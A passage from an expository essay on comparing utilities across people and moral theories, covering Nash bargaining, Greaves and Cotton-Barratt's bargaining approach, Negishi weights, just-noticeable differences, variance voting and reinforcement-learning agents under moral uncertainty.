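The proof starts from the outcome that maximizes the average logarithm of people's gains, weighted by the probabilities. With equal probabilities, this is the same as maximizing the product of the gains. Rescaling a person's utilities only adds a constant to the logarithm of their gain, so we can scale utilities so that everyone gains 1 from this outcome without changing which outcome is best. Suppose some other outcome had an average gain above 1 on this scale. Giving that outcome a small chance would raise the average gain. Because the logarithm has a slope of 1 at a gain of 1, the average logarithm would rise too, which is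 impossible because it is already at its maximum. So no outcome has an average gain above 1, and none can give everyone more than 1.

Garrabrant corrected his original claim after Caspar Oesterheld asked in a comment whether other outcomes might have the same property. Suppose Ada can get up to 1 whatever happens to Bo and Cy, whose utilities b and c must satisfy b² + c² ≤ 1. With scale factors of 0.1 for Ada, 0.6 for Bo and 0.8 for Cy, the outcome that gives them 1, 0.6 and 0.8 has the greatest scaled total. It also makes the smallest scaled gain as large as possible, because that gain is Ada's and she can't get more. Swapping Bo's and Cy's utilities, along with their scale factors, gives another outcome with both properties. The Nash solution differs from both outcomes, since it gives Bo and Cy about 0.71 each.

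The problem disappears if egalitarianism requires everyone's scaled gain to be equal. We can then set all the gains to 1. If the equal-gains outcome also has the greatest total, no alternative has an average gain above 1. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so no alternative has an average logarithm above 0. The equal-gains outcome has an average logarithm of 0, so it must be the Nash solution.

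### Nearer to the total or to equality

If we keep people's original units, the Nash solution for two people still lies between equal gains and the greatest total. This is because, as the first table shows, the solutions under those two rules fall on opposite sides of 5.77 when the scale factor moves away from 11.55.

Rachmilevitch argues that the Nash solution lies nearer to the greatest total than to equal gains. He sets each person's largest possible gain to 1 and defines a halfway rule, which maximizes the average of the total and the smallest gain. He proves that the Nash solution lies between the halfway outcome and the greatest total. But in Jill and Karl's case the halfway outcome is the equal-gains outcome, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two the Nash solution is nearer to. In the original units, Jill gets 5 under the greatest total, 5.77 under the Nash solution and 6.18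 under equal gains, so by plain distance the Nash solution is nearer to equal gains here.

In a 2023 paper, Rachmilevitch gives a criterion for whether the Nash division of a pie between two people is nearer to the greatest total or to equality. The Nash solution equalizes a ratio between them, which is the extra utility a person would get per unit of extra pie, divided by the utility they already have. He counts the solution as nearer to the greatest total if the ratio is below 1, and as nearer to equality if it is above 1. But the ratio depends on the unit in which we measure the pie. If the two people's utilities are x^0.5 and x^0.7, where x is a fraction of the pie, the ratio is 1.2. If we measure in half-pies instead, the ratio is 0.6, so the same division counts as nearer to the greatest total.

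With three people, the Nash solution may not lie between the two rules. Suppose they value the whole pie at 12, 6 and 1, and value any slice in proportion to its size. The greatest-total rule gives the whole pie to the first person, and the equal-gains rule gives everyone a gain of 0.8. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, so the second person gains 2, more than under either of the other rules.

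### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, put moral theories in the place of Jill and Karl. Let pᵢ be a person's credence in theory i, uᵢ(x) the choice-worthiness of x on that theory, and dᵢ its value at the disagreement point. The person should choose the option or lottery that maximizes

[u₁(x) − d₁]^p₁ × [u₂(x) − d₂]^p₂ × …

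When credences are used as exponents, dividing a theory into two identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent. Dividing a theory can change the result under a rule of following the most credible theory, since each copy may have less credence than a rival theory.

Suppose two theories assign these values to three options, with the disagreement point at zero:

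| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The bargaining approach and expected choice-worthiness with equal ranges both select the compromise, B, whenever the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. Under expected choice-worthiness, B scores 0.7, and A and C each score no more than the credence in the theory that favours them. The approaches differ only when the credence in one theory exceeds 0.7. At a credence of 0.8 in theory 1, expected choice-worthiness selects A, while bargaining selects a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B.

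Theories don't literally negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest three kinds of disagreement point:

- **The worst case.** Each theory gets the value of its worst option, either among all the options or among the undominated ones. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every theory and better on some.
- **The random dictator.** This is the lottery over the theories' favourite options that Armstrong used to set his later scale.
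- **An outside baseline.** The person does nothing, for instance, or does whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The choice affects the result. At a credence of 0.6 in theory 1, the worst case leads to B, but the random dictator leads to a lottery with about a 12 per cent chance of A.

Some related proposals suggest their own baselines. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine delegates who represent each theory in proportion to its credence. The delegates can make deals before a vote in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If they make no deals and vote for their favourites, the result is the random dictator. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* divides the person's resources among the theories' representatives in proportion to credence, so the natural baseline is for each representative to spend its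 share alone.

### Irrelevant options and separate choices

One of the standard axioms behind the Nash solution is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing unchosen options does not change the result, provided the disagreement point stays the same. If Jill could no longer get more than 6, the Nash solution would still give her 5.77, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give her 4.68 instead of 6.18. Luce and Raiffa suggested that such a change might be reasonable, because Jill's aspirations may depend on the most she could get.

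Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a weaker condition compelling, which is that dominated options should make no difference. In their example, Abdullah chooses between grant applications and divides his credence between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient species and one that counts only humans:

| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
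| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiments are not a serious contender, but including them changes which application bargaining selects. With equal credences, bargaining from the worst case among the other three applications selects disease eradication, with a product of gains of 5 × 9 against 0 for the other two. Including the rat experiments lowers the disagreement point on the first theory from 10 to −50. Cash transfers then win, with a product of 60 × 10 against 65 × 9 for disease eradication. The same switch occurs under range normalization. Both approaches can be fixed by computing the disagreement point or the spread over undominated options only, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this issue as roughly a draw.

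Bargaining does worse when someone faces several choices. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed sum either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, which value the combinations as follows:

| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
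| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision and bargains from the worst case, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk. If she takes the choices separately, she tosses a fair coin for each. The coin tosses have an expected value of 0 on each theory, compared with 9 for the compromise. Nobody can model a whole lifetime of choices as one decision, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this dependence on how one divides up decisions as a serious fault.

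They say that expected choice-worthiness has no direct counterpart to the problem if the theories value the two issues separately. That is true if Jenny uses the same scale for both choices. A narrow rule would produce a tie in each choice, so it could not reliably find the compromise either. Their argument therefore supports a broad scale as much as it counts against bargaining.

### Splitting a budget and resisting fanaticism

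The bargaining approach seems to explain why people like to divide their donations. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant find it intuitively attractive in many cases to split donations in proportion to credence, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Suppose James is unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. Under expected choice-worthiness, he should give everything to one cause unless the two tie, whereas under bargaining from the worst case he should split the money in proportion to his credences.

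But the formula depends only on each theory's expected gain, so it ranks the split no higher than a lottery that gives the whole budget to one cause, with chances equal to the donor's credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery, so bargaining apparently doesn't capture their reasons for splitting, even though it recommends a split.

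Nash bargaining has a better claim to resist fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects can't suffer but devotes her life to helping them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. If she has two options and bargaining starts from each theory's worst option, a theory with 1 per cent credence gets only a 1 per cent chance of deciding what she does, however high its stakes.

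This protection depends on the disagreement point. Suppose a theory with 99 per cent credence assigns 1 to option A and 0 to option B, and a theory with 1 per cent credence assigns 0 to A and 1 to B. If disagreement is worth −200 on the more credible theory and 0 on the less credible one, bargaining selects B with certainty. On the more credible theory, the gain over disagreement is 201 from A and 200 from B, a difference of only about 0.5 per cent. The result is the same whenever disagreement is worth less than −99 on the more credible theory.

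In their closing section, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer expected choice-worthiness, with the theories scaled to have equal spread, to bargaining. They mention range and standard deviation as measures of spread but don't choose between them. They prefer this approach because bargaining depends on how one divides up decisions and treats a gamble between extremes as no worse than a real compromise. They consider fanaticism the most plausible ground for resisting their conclusion. They keep this verdict in the abstract of a 2023 working-paper version, but in the abstract of the published *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) they call it an open question which approach is superior.

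## Scaling by the marginal value of a standard good or money

Another way to set the units is to pick something that everyone wants, such as a dollar, and assume that a little more of it is worth the same to everyone. This rule needs no list of options and no disagreement point. If w is how much of the standard good a person has now, the divisor is the value of one more unit:

u(w + 1) − u(w)

When a unit of the standard good is small compared with the amount w that a person has, the utility they gain from one more unit is close to u′(w), the slope of their utility function. If the standard is a dollar, dividing by this gain gives a small benefit for which someone would pay at most $30 a scaled value of about 30. Adding scaled utilities then amounts to adding up what people are willing to pay.

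### Wealth as a scale factor

An extra dollar usually matters less to people the more they have. A common model takes the utility of wealth w to be ln w, which has a slope of 1/w. Dividing by this slope multiplies each person's utility by their wealth. Suppose Lena has $10,000 and Mo has $100,000, and a new library would raise each one's utility by 0.001. After scaling, the library counts for 10 for Lena and 100 for Mo.

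Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, objects that using money as a proxy for utility favours the rich and lets a wealthy minority buy the policy it wants. If nine people like Lena would each pay 1 per cent of their wealth for a pool, and a millionaire would pay 0.1 per cent for a library, the library wins by $1,000 to $900.

The rule also opposes any redistribution of money. Here is what happens to the scaled utilities if Lena or Mo gives the other $1,000:

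| Transfer | Lena | Mo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Mo to Lena | +953 | −1,005 | −52 |
| From Lena to Mo | −1,054 | +995 | −59 |

Without scaling, the transfer to Lena would raise the sum of their utilities by 0.085. With scaling, a transfer in either direction lowers the sum. The scaled result holds for any utility functions with diminishing returns, because moving a dollar between two people can raise the sum only if the dollar is worth more to one of them than to the other, and the rule sets that value equal for both at whatever distribution exists. If Lena and Mo had each other's wealth, that distribution would count as optimal instead.

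### Negishi weights in climate economics

Economists call these scale factors Negishi weights, after Takashi Negishi, and use them in integrated assessment models, which model the climate and the economy together. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, explains that the weights keep the current distribution of income between world regions fixed. Without them, maximizing global welfare in these models would mean equalizing income across regions. Stanton calls the weights a key ethical assumption that most users of the models have never heard of.

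One reason to use Negishi weights is to stop a climate model from recommending huge transfers that no government will make. But the weights also change how the model values climate damage. Suppose a cut in emissions costs Mo $100 and spares Lena $50 of damage. With Negishi weights, the cut lowers the total by about 50, so the model rejects it. With equal weights, the model accepts the cut because Lena's utility rises by about 0.005 and Mo's falls by about 0.001, although no money passes between them. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on Stanton's article argues that good policies weight effects on everyone's utility equally even if global redistribution will never happen. A modeller who wants to rule out transfers can forbid them and keep the weights equal.

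*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) studies how regional weights affect the best carbon price, in theory and in simulations with the climate-economics model RICE. Economists have long known that this price is highly sensitive to the discount rate, which weights people by when they live. According to the paper, economists have paid comparatively little attention to weights based on where people live.

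### One dollar for every moral theory

A commenter on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving one dollar the same value under every moral theory. The commenter thought this had its own problems but would lead to saner behaviour than range normalization, because extremely remote possibilities wouldn't determine what someone does.

The commenter's main worry was about theories on which money doesn't matter. The case of Sophie, who had to choose between lying to a murderer and losing her family, illustrates the problem. Suppose $5,000 is enough to save a life, so that her four relatives are worth $20,000 on her utilitarian theory. Suppose money matters a little on the theory forbidding lies, and a lie is as bad as losing a billion dollars. At 1 per cent credence in that theory, the lie counts for $10 million and her family for $19,800. If money has no value at all on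 that theory, its divisor is zero and the rule is undefined.

To reduce this risk, the commenter proposed replacing the dollar with a very broad basket of resources, such as a sliver of everything one owns, because a theory that gives no value to money may still value time or health. The commenter also found it less alarming to give a large weight to a theory with nothing to gain, since such a theory would hopefully not require any resources. Sophie's case casts doubt on this, because the ban on lying requires her to give up her family, though none of her money.

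Someone objected that the value of a dollar reflects only the local properties of a utility function, so two functions that are very close together can get very different weights. Suppose two theories value every dollar at 1, except that one values the next dollar at only 0.01. The theories never differ by more than 0.99, but the one that values the next dollar less gets a scale factor 100 times as large. Range normalization takes the whole function into account, and Armstrong's version uses the expected utility of policies, so merely possible outcomes affect it less.

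The commenter replied that most actual decisions concern local changes. Diminishing returns also link the value of the next dollar to the rest of the function, especially for someone who can gamble. In the example, staking the next dollar on a fair 1 per cent chance of $100 is worth about 0.99 on the odd theory, so a dollar is worth almost as much on that theory as on the other. But gambling doesn't help when, on some theory, the next $100 has value and any further money has none. That theory gets the same scale factor as one on which the next million dollars all matter equally, even though far more is at stake on the second theory.

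### How the scale feeds back on itself

The commenter later conceded a more serious mistake. The original idea assumed that making a theory better off reduces its weight, which would keep the theories in balance. It actually increases the weight, because an extra dollar is then worth less according to that theory, and the theory's utilities are divided by that smaller value.

Suppose a donor divides a budget between the causes that two theories favour, and each theory's utility is the logarithm of the share spent on its cause. Let p be the credence in theory 1 and s its current share. A little more money has a value of 1/s on theory 1 and 1/(1 − s) on theory 2, so the scale factors are s and 1 − s. The donor then chooses a new share x to maximize

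p s ln x + (1 − p)(1 − s) ln(1 − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x/(1 − x) = [p/(1 − p)] × [s/(1 − s)]

With equal credences, x equals s, so the method recommends whatever split the donor started with. If a donor happens to spend 90 per cent on one cause, it recommends 90 per cent, just as Negishi weights make the existing distribution of income count as optimal.

With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, each rescaling multiplies the ratio of the two shares by 1.5:

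| Times rescaled | Theory 1's share | Theory 2's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |

After twelve rescalings, theory 1 has more than 99 per cent of the budget. If returns diminish faster than logarithmically, the process slows down but doesn't stop. Each rescaling counts a theory's credence one more time, whereas the random-dictator scale in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* counted it twice.

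The donor can avoid the spiral by setting the scale once, at some reference split. With an even split as the reference, the answer is 60/40. But a reference of 20/80 gives 27/73 for the same credences, so the choice of reference needs a justification. The commenter ended up thinking that equal dollars were still a sensible approach for value learning, in which an AI system learns what people value, but not for moral uncertainty.

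The commenter also proposed dividing each theory's utilities by the difference in utility between its best policy and the chosen one. This failed because of the same mistake: a theory that does well has a small difference and therefore a large weight. The commenter noted that dividing by the gain over a default avoids this, because the divisor then grows as the theory does better. If the chosen policy also maximizes the sum of the utilities scaled this way, it is the Nash solution.

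### Paying for control with utility

Armstrong's July 2019 post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes several of the other rules in terms of willingness to pay, but with a person's own utility as the currency. Each rule divides the person's utilities by the most they would pay to swap one particular outcome for another. A nemesis here is someone who always chooses what is worst for that person.

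| Rule | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A nemesis decides | The person decides |
| Max-mean | Chance decides | The person decides |
| Mean-min | A nemesis decides | Chance decides |
| Mean difference | The worse of two random outcomes | The better of the two |
| Mutual worth bargaining | The default option | The person decides |

Scaling by the mean difference divides by the average payment over all such pairs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses much the same scale as mutual worth bargaining but equalizes the scaled gains instead of maximizing their total.

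Readers of the post wondered what it means to pay utility. One explained that people accept something bad outside the situation to get a better outcome within it, and that nobody would accept a trade that left them worse off overall. In practice, people often pay in dollars. Suppose Lena would pay $500 to decide the town's plans herself instead of leaving them to chance, and Mo would pay $5,000. Max-mean normalization counts these as equal amounts of utility, while the dollar rule counts Mo's as ten times larger. Describing both rules in terms of payment shows what each equalizes, but gives no reason to prefer either.

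Armstrong thinks that variance normalization and the Nash solution don't fit this pattern, because they depend on the square of utility. Both can fit if the swap is less simple. On the Nash solution's scale, everyone gains the same amount from the agreement, so everyone would give up the same amount to avoid disagreement. For variance normalization, people swap utility for a little extra voting weight. Under the assumptions of the voting argument, the expected benefit of that weight is proportional to the variance of a person's scaled utilities, so people with equal variances would give up equal amounts for it. However, the amount given up in the Nash swap is unknown until one has found the solution, and the amount given up for voting weight depends on how often each pair of options nearly ties.

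### The smallest noticeable difference

The value of a dollar varies with wealth, so some economists have looked for a unit in people's experience instead. Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice should count equally for everyone. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz suggested counting how many distinguishable levels a change moves each person up or down, and adding the counts. This amounts to dividing each person's utility by their just-noticeable difference, the smallest gap in utility they can detect.

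In 1975, Yew-Kwang Ng argued for using the just-noticeable difference as the unit of utility. His main premise, applied to two people, is that a change is an improvement if one of them prefers it and the other can't tell the difference. Suppose Nora gains one noticeable step while Owen loses slightly less than one. Owen doesn't notice, so the change is an improvement, and Nora's step must be worth at least as much as Owen's loss. The same is true if they exchange roles, and the loss can be as close to a full step as we like, so their steps must be worth the same. More recently, Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa used a related condition to derive weights inversely proportional to people's just-noticeable differences.

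Money counts very differently under this unit than under the dollar rule. If people notice a rise in income only when it reaches 10 per cent, doubling anyone's income is worth about seven steps, whether they start with $10,000 or $100,000. An extra dollar for Lena therefore counts ten times as much as an extra dollar for Mo.

But people can notice a difference without caring much about it. If Nora is a trained taster who can distinguish 100 levels of quality between the worst wine and the best, and Owen can distinguish only ten, the rule gives her ten times as much at stake in the choice of wine, though he may enjoy a good bottle just as much. Similarly, a doubling of income counts as about 14 steps for someone who notices a 5 per cent rise, but about seven for someone who notices only rises of 10 per cent or more.

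### Values that two theories share

Moral theories have no sensations to measure, but they may value some of the same things for the same reasons. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes Clara, who is certain that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. She has credence p in a theory on which only pleasure matters and 1 − p in a theory on which both do. Let a hedon be a unit of pleasure, and an aestheton the amount of beauty that the broader theory values as much as a hedon. Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, so the hedon can serve as the common unit, and an option's expected value is

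hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

If a day at the beach brings 10 hedons, and a day at a gallery brings 6 hedons and 8 aesthetons, Clara should choose the gallery when p is below one half.

Clara has a reason to use pleasure as the standard in every case, because her theories agree about what pleasure is and why it matters. This approach needs more than a case in which two theories happen to agree on ratios. Sepielli proposed in 2009 that such agreement could fix the unit, but Tarsney reports that Sepielli abandoned the idea because it can give inconsistent units, as in the earlier example of the life-extending drug.

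If Clara also has some credence in a theory that values only knowledge, she can compare it with the pleasure-only theory through a third theory that values both goods. This works as long as the exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge is the same in every theory that values both.

Shared values do not always justify a shared unit. Suppose Clara believes that only pleasure matters because she thinks moral facts are independent of people's attitudes, and she would accept the broader theory only if morality came from what people happen to care about. Tarsney sees no obvious reason why pleasure would be equally valuable on both views.

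Sometimes a shared value only narrows the possibilities. Simone divides her credence equally between utilitarianism and a sufficientarian theory, which gives twice as much weight to people below some threshold of wellbeing as to people above it. The sufficientarian theory may give more weight than utilitarianism to people below the threshold, or less weight to people above it. Tarsney thinks that the explanation behind the theory can settle this. For example, if deprivation is bad in addition to the suffering it causes, the theory gives more weight to the worse off. If the theory offers no explanation, its weight for people below the threshold may be anywhere from one to two times the utilitarian weight. Suppose Simone can give either 10 units of wellbeing to someone below the threshold or a larger amount to someone above it. She should help the worse-off person if the larger amount is less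 than 13.3 units and the better-off person if it is more than 15, so her choice is unsettled only between those amounts.

### Choosing a standard

Different standards can give very different scales. Suppose Lena would trade an hour of free time for $10 and Mo would trade one for $100. If the standard is a dollar, a dollar counts the same for both. If it is an hour, Lena's dollar counts for ten times as much as Mo's. If it is a basket of one hour and $10, the basket is worth $20 to Lena and $110 to Mo, so her dollar counts for 5.5 times as much as his. A basket is less likely than a single good to be useless to someone, but its contents still determine how people's utilities are weighed against each other.

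The standard should also be something whose value is not in doubt. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a chicken's suffering matters as much as a person's and that it matters a hundredth as much. If a person's suffering always counts as 1, a chicken's averages 0.505, so a person counts for about two chickens. If a chicken's suffering always counts as 1, a person counts for 50.5 chickens on average. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (MichaelStJules, 2024) treats the problem as uncertainty about other animals relative to what people experience directly, which favours the human standard. Clara can use pleasure for the same reason, since it is the one good whose value she is sure of.

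Money does badly by this test when the question is how to divide money, because its marginal value to each person depends on how it is divided. It does better when people have similar wealth and the sums are small. If Lena's neighbours all have about $10,000 and are choosing between a library and a pool, an extra dollar benefits each of them about equally, so adding up what each would pay gives a reasonable ranking.

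Pivato argues that many decisions, such as whether to transfer wealth from the fabulously rich to the abject poor, need only crude comparisons rather than an exact standard. It is fairly uncontroversial, for example, that someone who is healthy and safe is better off than someone dying of a haemorrhagic fever. The dollar rule compares the rich and the poor exactly, but it always recommends against the transfer.

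## Machines that weigh several moral theories

Clara could compare two of her theories because both value pleasure. She might also take seriously a theory that shares no values with them, or one that merely ranks options. *Moral Uncertainty* proposes a different method for each case:

| What the theories provide | Method |
|---|---|
| Strengths of reasons on a shared scale | Highest expected choice-worthiness |
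| Strengths of reasons without a shared unit | Variance voting |
| Only a ranking of the options | The Borda rule |

The Borda rule scores an option under each theory by taking the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, then weights each score by the credence in that theory. In the book's example, Jason must hire one of three applicants. He has 30 per cent credence in a theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40 per cent in one that ranks them C, A, B. First place is worth 2 points, second place 0 and last place −2, so C wins with 0.2, ahead of A with 0 and B with −0.2.

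### Combining the three methods

Someone who has theories of all three kinds could combine them in stages. They would merge the comparable theories, use variance voting to combine the result with the incomparable ones, and then apply the Borda rule to that result and the mere rankings. The book rejects this procedure because of cases like the following, in which T2 and T3 share a scale:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
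|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4/9 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| T2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Merging T2 and T3 gives 8 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C. The merged theory has 5/9 of the credence, so C wins the Borda vote. If the person then rules out T2, T1 has 4/7 of the credence and A wins. A therefore gains when the person loses credence in a theory that ranks it first.

The authors tentatively prefer a single step that gives Borda scores the same variance as the other theories' values. Theories on a shared scale all get the same scale factor, based on the variance of all their values together, because scaling them separately would destroy the comparison between them. First place on T1 then counts as much as 10 points above the average on T2 or T3, and A wins both before and after the person rules out T2.

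Tarsney pointed out that uncertainty about facts can bring the problem back. Suppose T1 now has values of 20, 10 and 0, and a single theory replaces T2 and T3. This theory has T2's values if the facts are one way and T3's if they are another, and its expected values are again 8, 10 and 12. If these are scaled to have the same variance as T1's values, C wins, but learning that the facts are those that give T3's values makes A win. The authors tentatively propose taking one expectation over facts and theories together, although this overrides any moral theory that rejects expected value as a guide to risky choices. Keeping the same scale factors before and after learning the facts would also work, because the gap between 8 and 12 would then stay small.

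### Agents that learn by trial and error

Kyle Bogosian suggested this approach for machines in 2017, and Ecoffet and Lehman built the first working agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, or state, and the rule it learns is called its policy. Such an agent normally maximizes a single reward, but in this paper each moral theory has its own.

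Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future choice-worthiness, on theory i, of taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. Let μᵢ(s) be its average over the k actions available in that state, and Cᵢ the credence in the theory. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

where the sum is over theories and

σᵢ² = the average over states of (1/k) Σₐ [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)]²

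This has the same form as the expected variance that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend, but the weights come from how often the agent visits each state, not from a prior. The reference set therefore depends on the policy. Since the policy also depends on the scale factors, the agent has to learn the policy and the scale factors together.

An agent that scales theories by their variance sometimes can't settle on a policy, because the variances depend on what it does. Suppose two equally credible theories disagree by 100 points each about whether to go left or right. If the agent goes left, as theory 2 recommends, it faces a second choice on which the theories agree, with a gap between the options of 4 points on theory 1 and 20 on theory 2. The average variance across the two choices is then 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2, so theory 1 gets the larger scale factor and the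 agent switches to going right. Going right leads to a similar choice with the gaps reversed, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that could instead go each way half the time, but they did not need it in their experiments, where the variances settled.

### Deriving the formula from a voting budget

Ecoffet and Lehman derive the formula from a system they call Nash voting, which is different from Nash bargaining. Each theory becomes a separate learning agent with a voting budget. At every step, the agent can vote for or against each action, and larger votes use more of its budget. The action with the highest credence-weighted vote total is chosen.

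All theories have the same budget, and credence multiplies their votes. If credence multiplied the budgets instead, splitting a theory could change the result. Suppose casting v votes uses v² of a theory's budget. If deontology, which judges acts by rules, has a budget of 0.4 and utilitarianism has 0.6, utilitarianism wins by √0.6 votes to √0.4, or 0.77 to 0.63. But if deontology splits into two versions with 0.2 each, their votes add up to 0.89 and they win.

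To get variance voting, require each theory's votes to represent its values faithfully:

Vᵢ(s, a) = [Qᵢ(s, a) − βᵢ(s)] / αᵢ

Suppose the agent will pass through a fixed sequence of n states, votes cost their squares, and the budget is nk. The constant βᵢ(s) can't affect which action wins, so the theory does best to choose the cheapest value, which is the average μᵢ(s). It then makes its votes as large as it can afford:

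Σₛ Σₐ [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)]² / αᵢ² = nk

Solving for αᵢ² gives the average variance σᵢ².

This adds little to the earlier arguments for variance, because the result depends on how the cost of a vote is defined. If the cost is the vote's absolute size, the median is the βᵢ(s) that minimizes it, and the same steps lead to median-deviation normalization. Ecoffet and Lehman used absolute costs in their main experiments with Nash voting because squared costs made training less stable.

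### Trolley problems on a grid

The agents faced four versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it towards one person. X varies from 1 to 10. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes.

| Version | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
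| Classic | The more credible theory always wins | Switches more often as X rises |
| Double: switching harms two, pushing a large man harms one | Pushes or does nothing | Often switches, as a compromise |
| Guard: the agent must lie to a guard before pushing | Almost never tells a pointless lie | Almost never tells a pointless lie |
| Doomsday: the agent can also harm a huge number | Unaffected | Switches less often |

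In the classic trolley problem, Nash voting ignores the stakes because each theory uses its whole voting budget on the only decision it faces. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode, with one budget for both, the theories kept some of it for the second problem if little was at stake in the first. Variance voting responds to the stakes because its scale is an average over many values of X. If the average covered only a narrow range of X, variance voting would ignore the stakes too.

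In the double version, pushing, switching and doing nothing have values of −4, −1 and 0 under deontology, and −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism. If the agent chose directly among the three, with equal credence in each theory and every X from 1 to 10 equally likely, variance voting would switch whenever X was above about 3.3. Nash voting misses the compromise of switching because the more credible theory can always outvote its rival completely.

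The doomsday option is worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology, so neither would ever choose it. But it raises the variance of utilitarianism far more. In the same simplified setting, the credence in utilitarianism needed for switching to win is:

| People on the track | Without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

Deleting options that every theory rejects would fix this case, but the doomsday option would have to stay if a third theory with a tiny credence favoured it.

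Standard Q-learning caused a problem in the guard version because it calculates each theory's values as if the agent will follow that theory at every later step. Utilitarianism then favours lying to the guard because its values assume that the push will follow, but deontology often wins the next vote. The agent has then lied without saving anyone, which is worse than doing nothing according to deontology and no better according to utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by calculating values from the action the agent actually takes next.

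Each agent was trained only once, and Nash voting was often unstable. The failures matter more than the successes, because an unwanted option that changes the decision on a tiny grid can also change it in a larger world.

### A definition of fanaticism

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) defines fanaticism in terms of dominant sets of theories. A set is dominant if a method ranks the options as it would if those were the only theories, even though the remaining theories alone would produce a different ranking. A method is k-fanatical if, for any options and any starting theories, one can add a dominant set whose total credence is at most k. It is Pascalian if this holds for every k, however small. A method isn't fanatical merely because a theory can break a tie between two others, since the theory couldn't break a tie from every starting point.

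Their example is a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. There is a 50 per cent chance that four people are behind the left door, and one person has visibly collapsed in the right room.

| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Maximizing expected choice-worthiness sends the robot to the right, against the theory with 99 per cent of the credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that this method is Pascalian, since an added theory can have gaps large enough to make up for any credence. They propose two alternatives:

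- **The trimmed mean.** For each option, discard the theories that give it the lowest values, up to a total credence of k, and do the same for the highest. Then take the weighted sum of the rest. This is fanatical only for credences above k.
- **The highest median.** Choose the option with the highest credence-weighted median value. This is never fanatical.

Trimming 10 per cent at each end makes the robot go left, as does using the median. But once one theory has more than half the credence, the median depends only on that theory, however much is at stake on the others. Szabo and colleagues therefore lean towards moderate trimming.

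Both alternatives also require more comparability between theories than a sum does. Suppose three equally credible theories assign option a values of 1, 0 and 4, and option b values of 0, 2 and 3. The medians are 1 and 2, so b wins. Adding 10 to both of the first theory's values leaves its preferences unchanged, but the medians become 4 and 3, and a wins. Szabo and colleagues assume that all the theories' values, including their zeros, are comparable, so their methods can't replace variance voting where theories have no common unit.

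Variance voting is not fanatical by this definition. A theory whose stakes all lie in the choice between two options has the largest possible scaled gap between them. If that theory has more than half the credence, the other theories can't outweigh it, so domination is impossible from some starting points. But Sophie's ban on lying still outweighed her family at 1 per cent credence, so the definition misses some cases that seem fanatical.

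### Credences that change with the option

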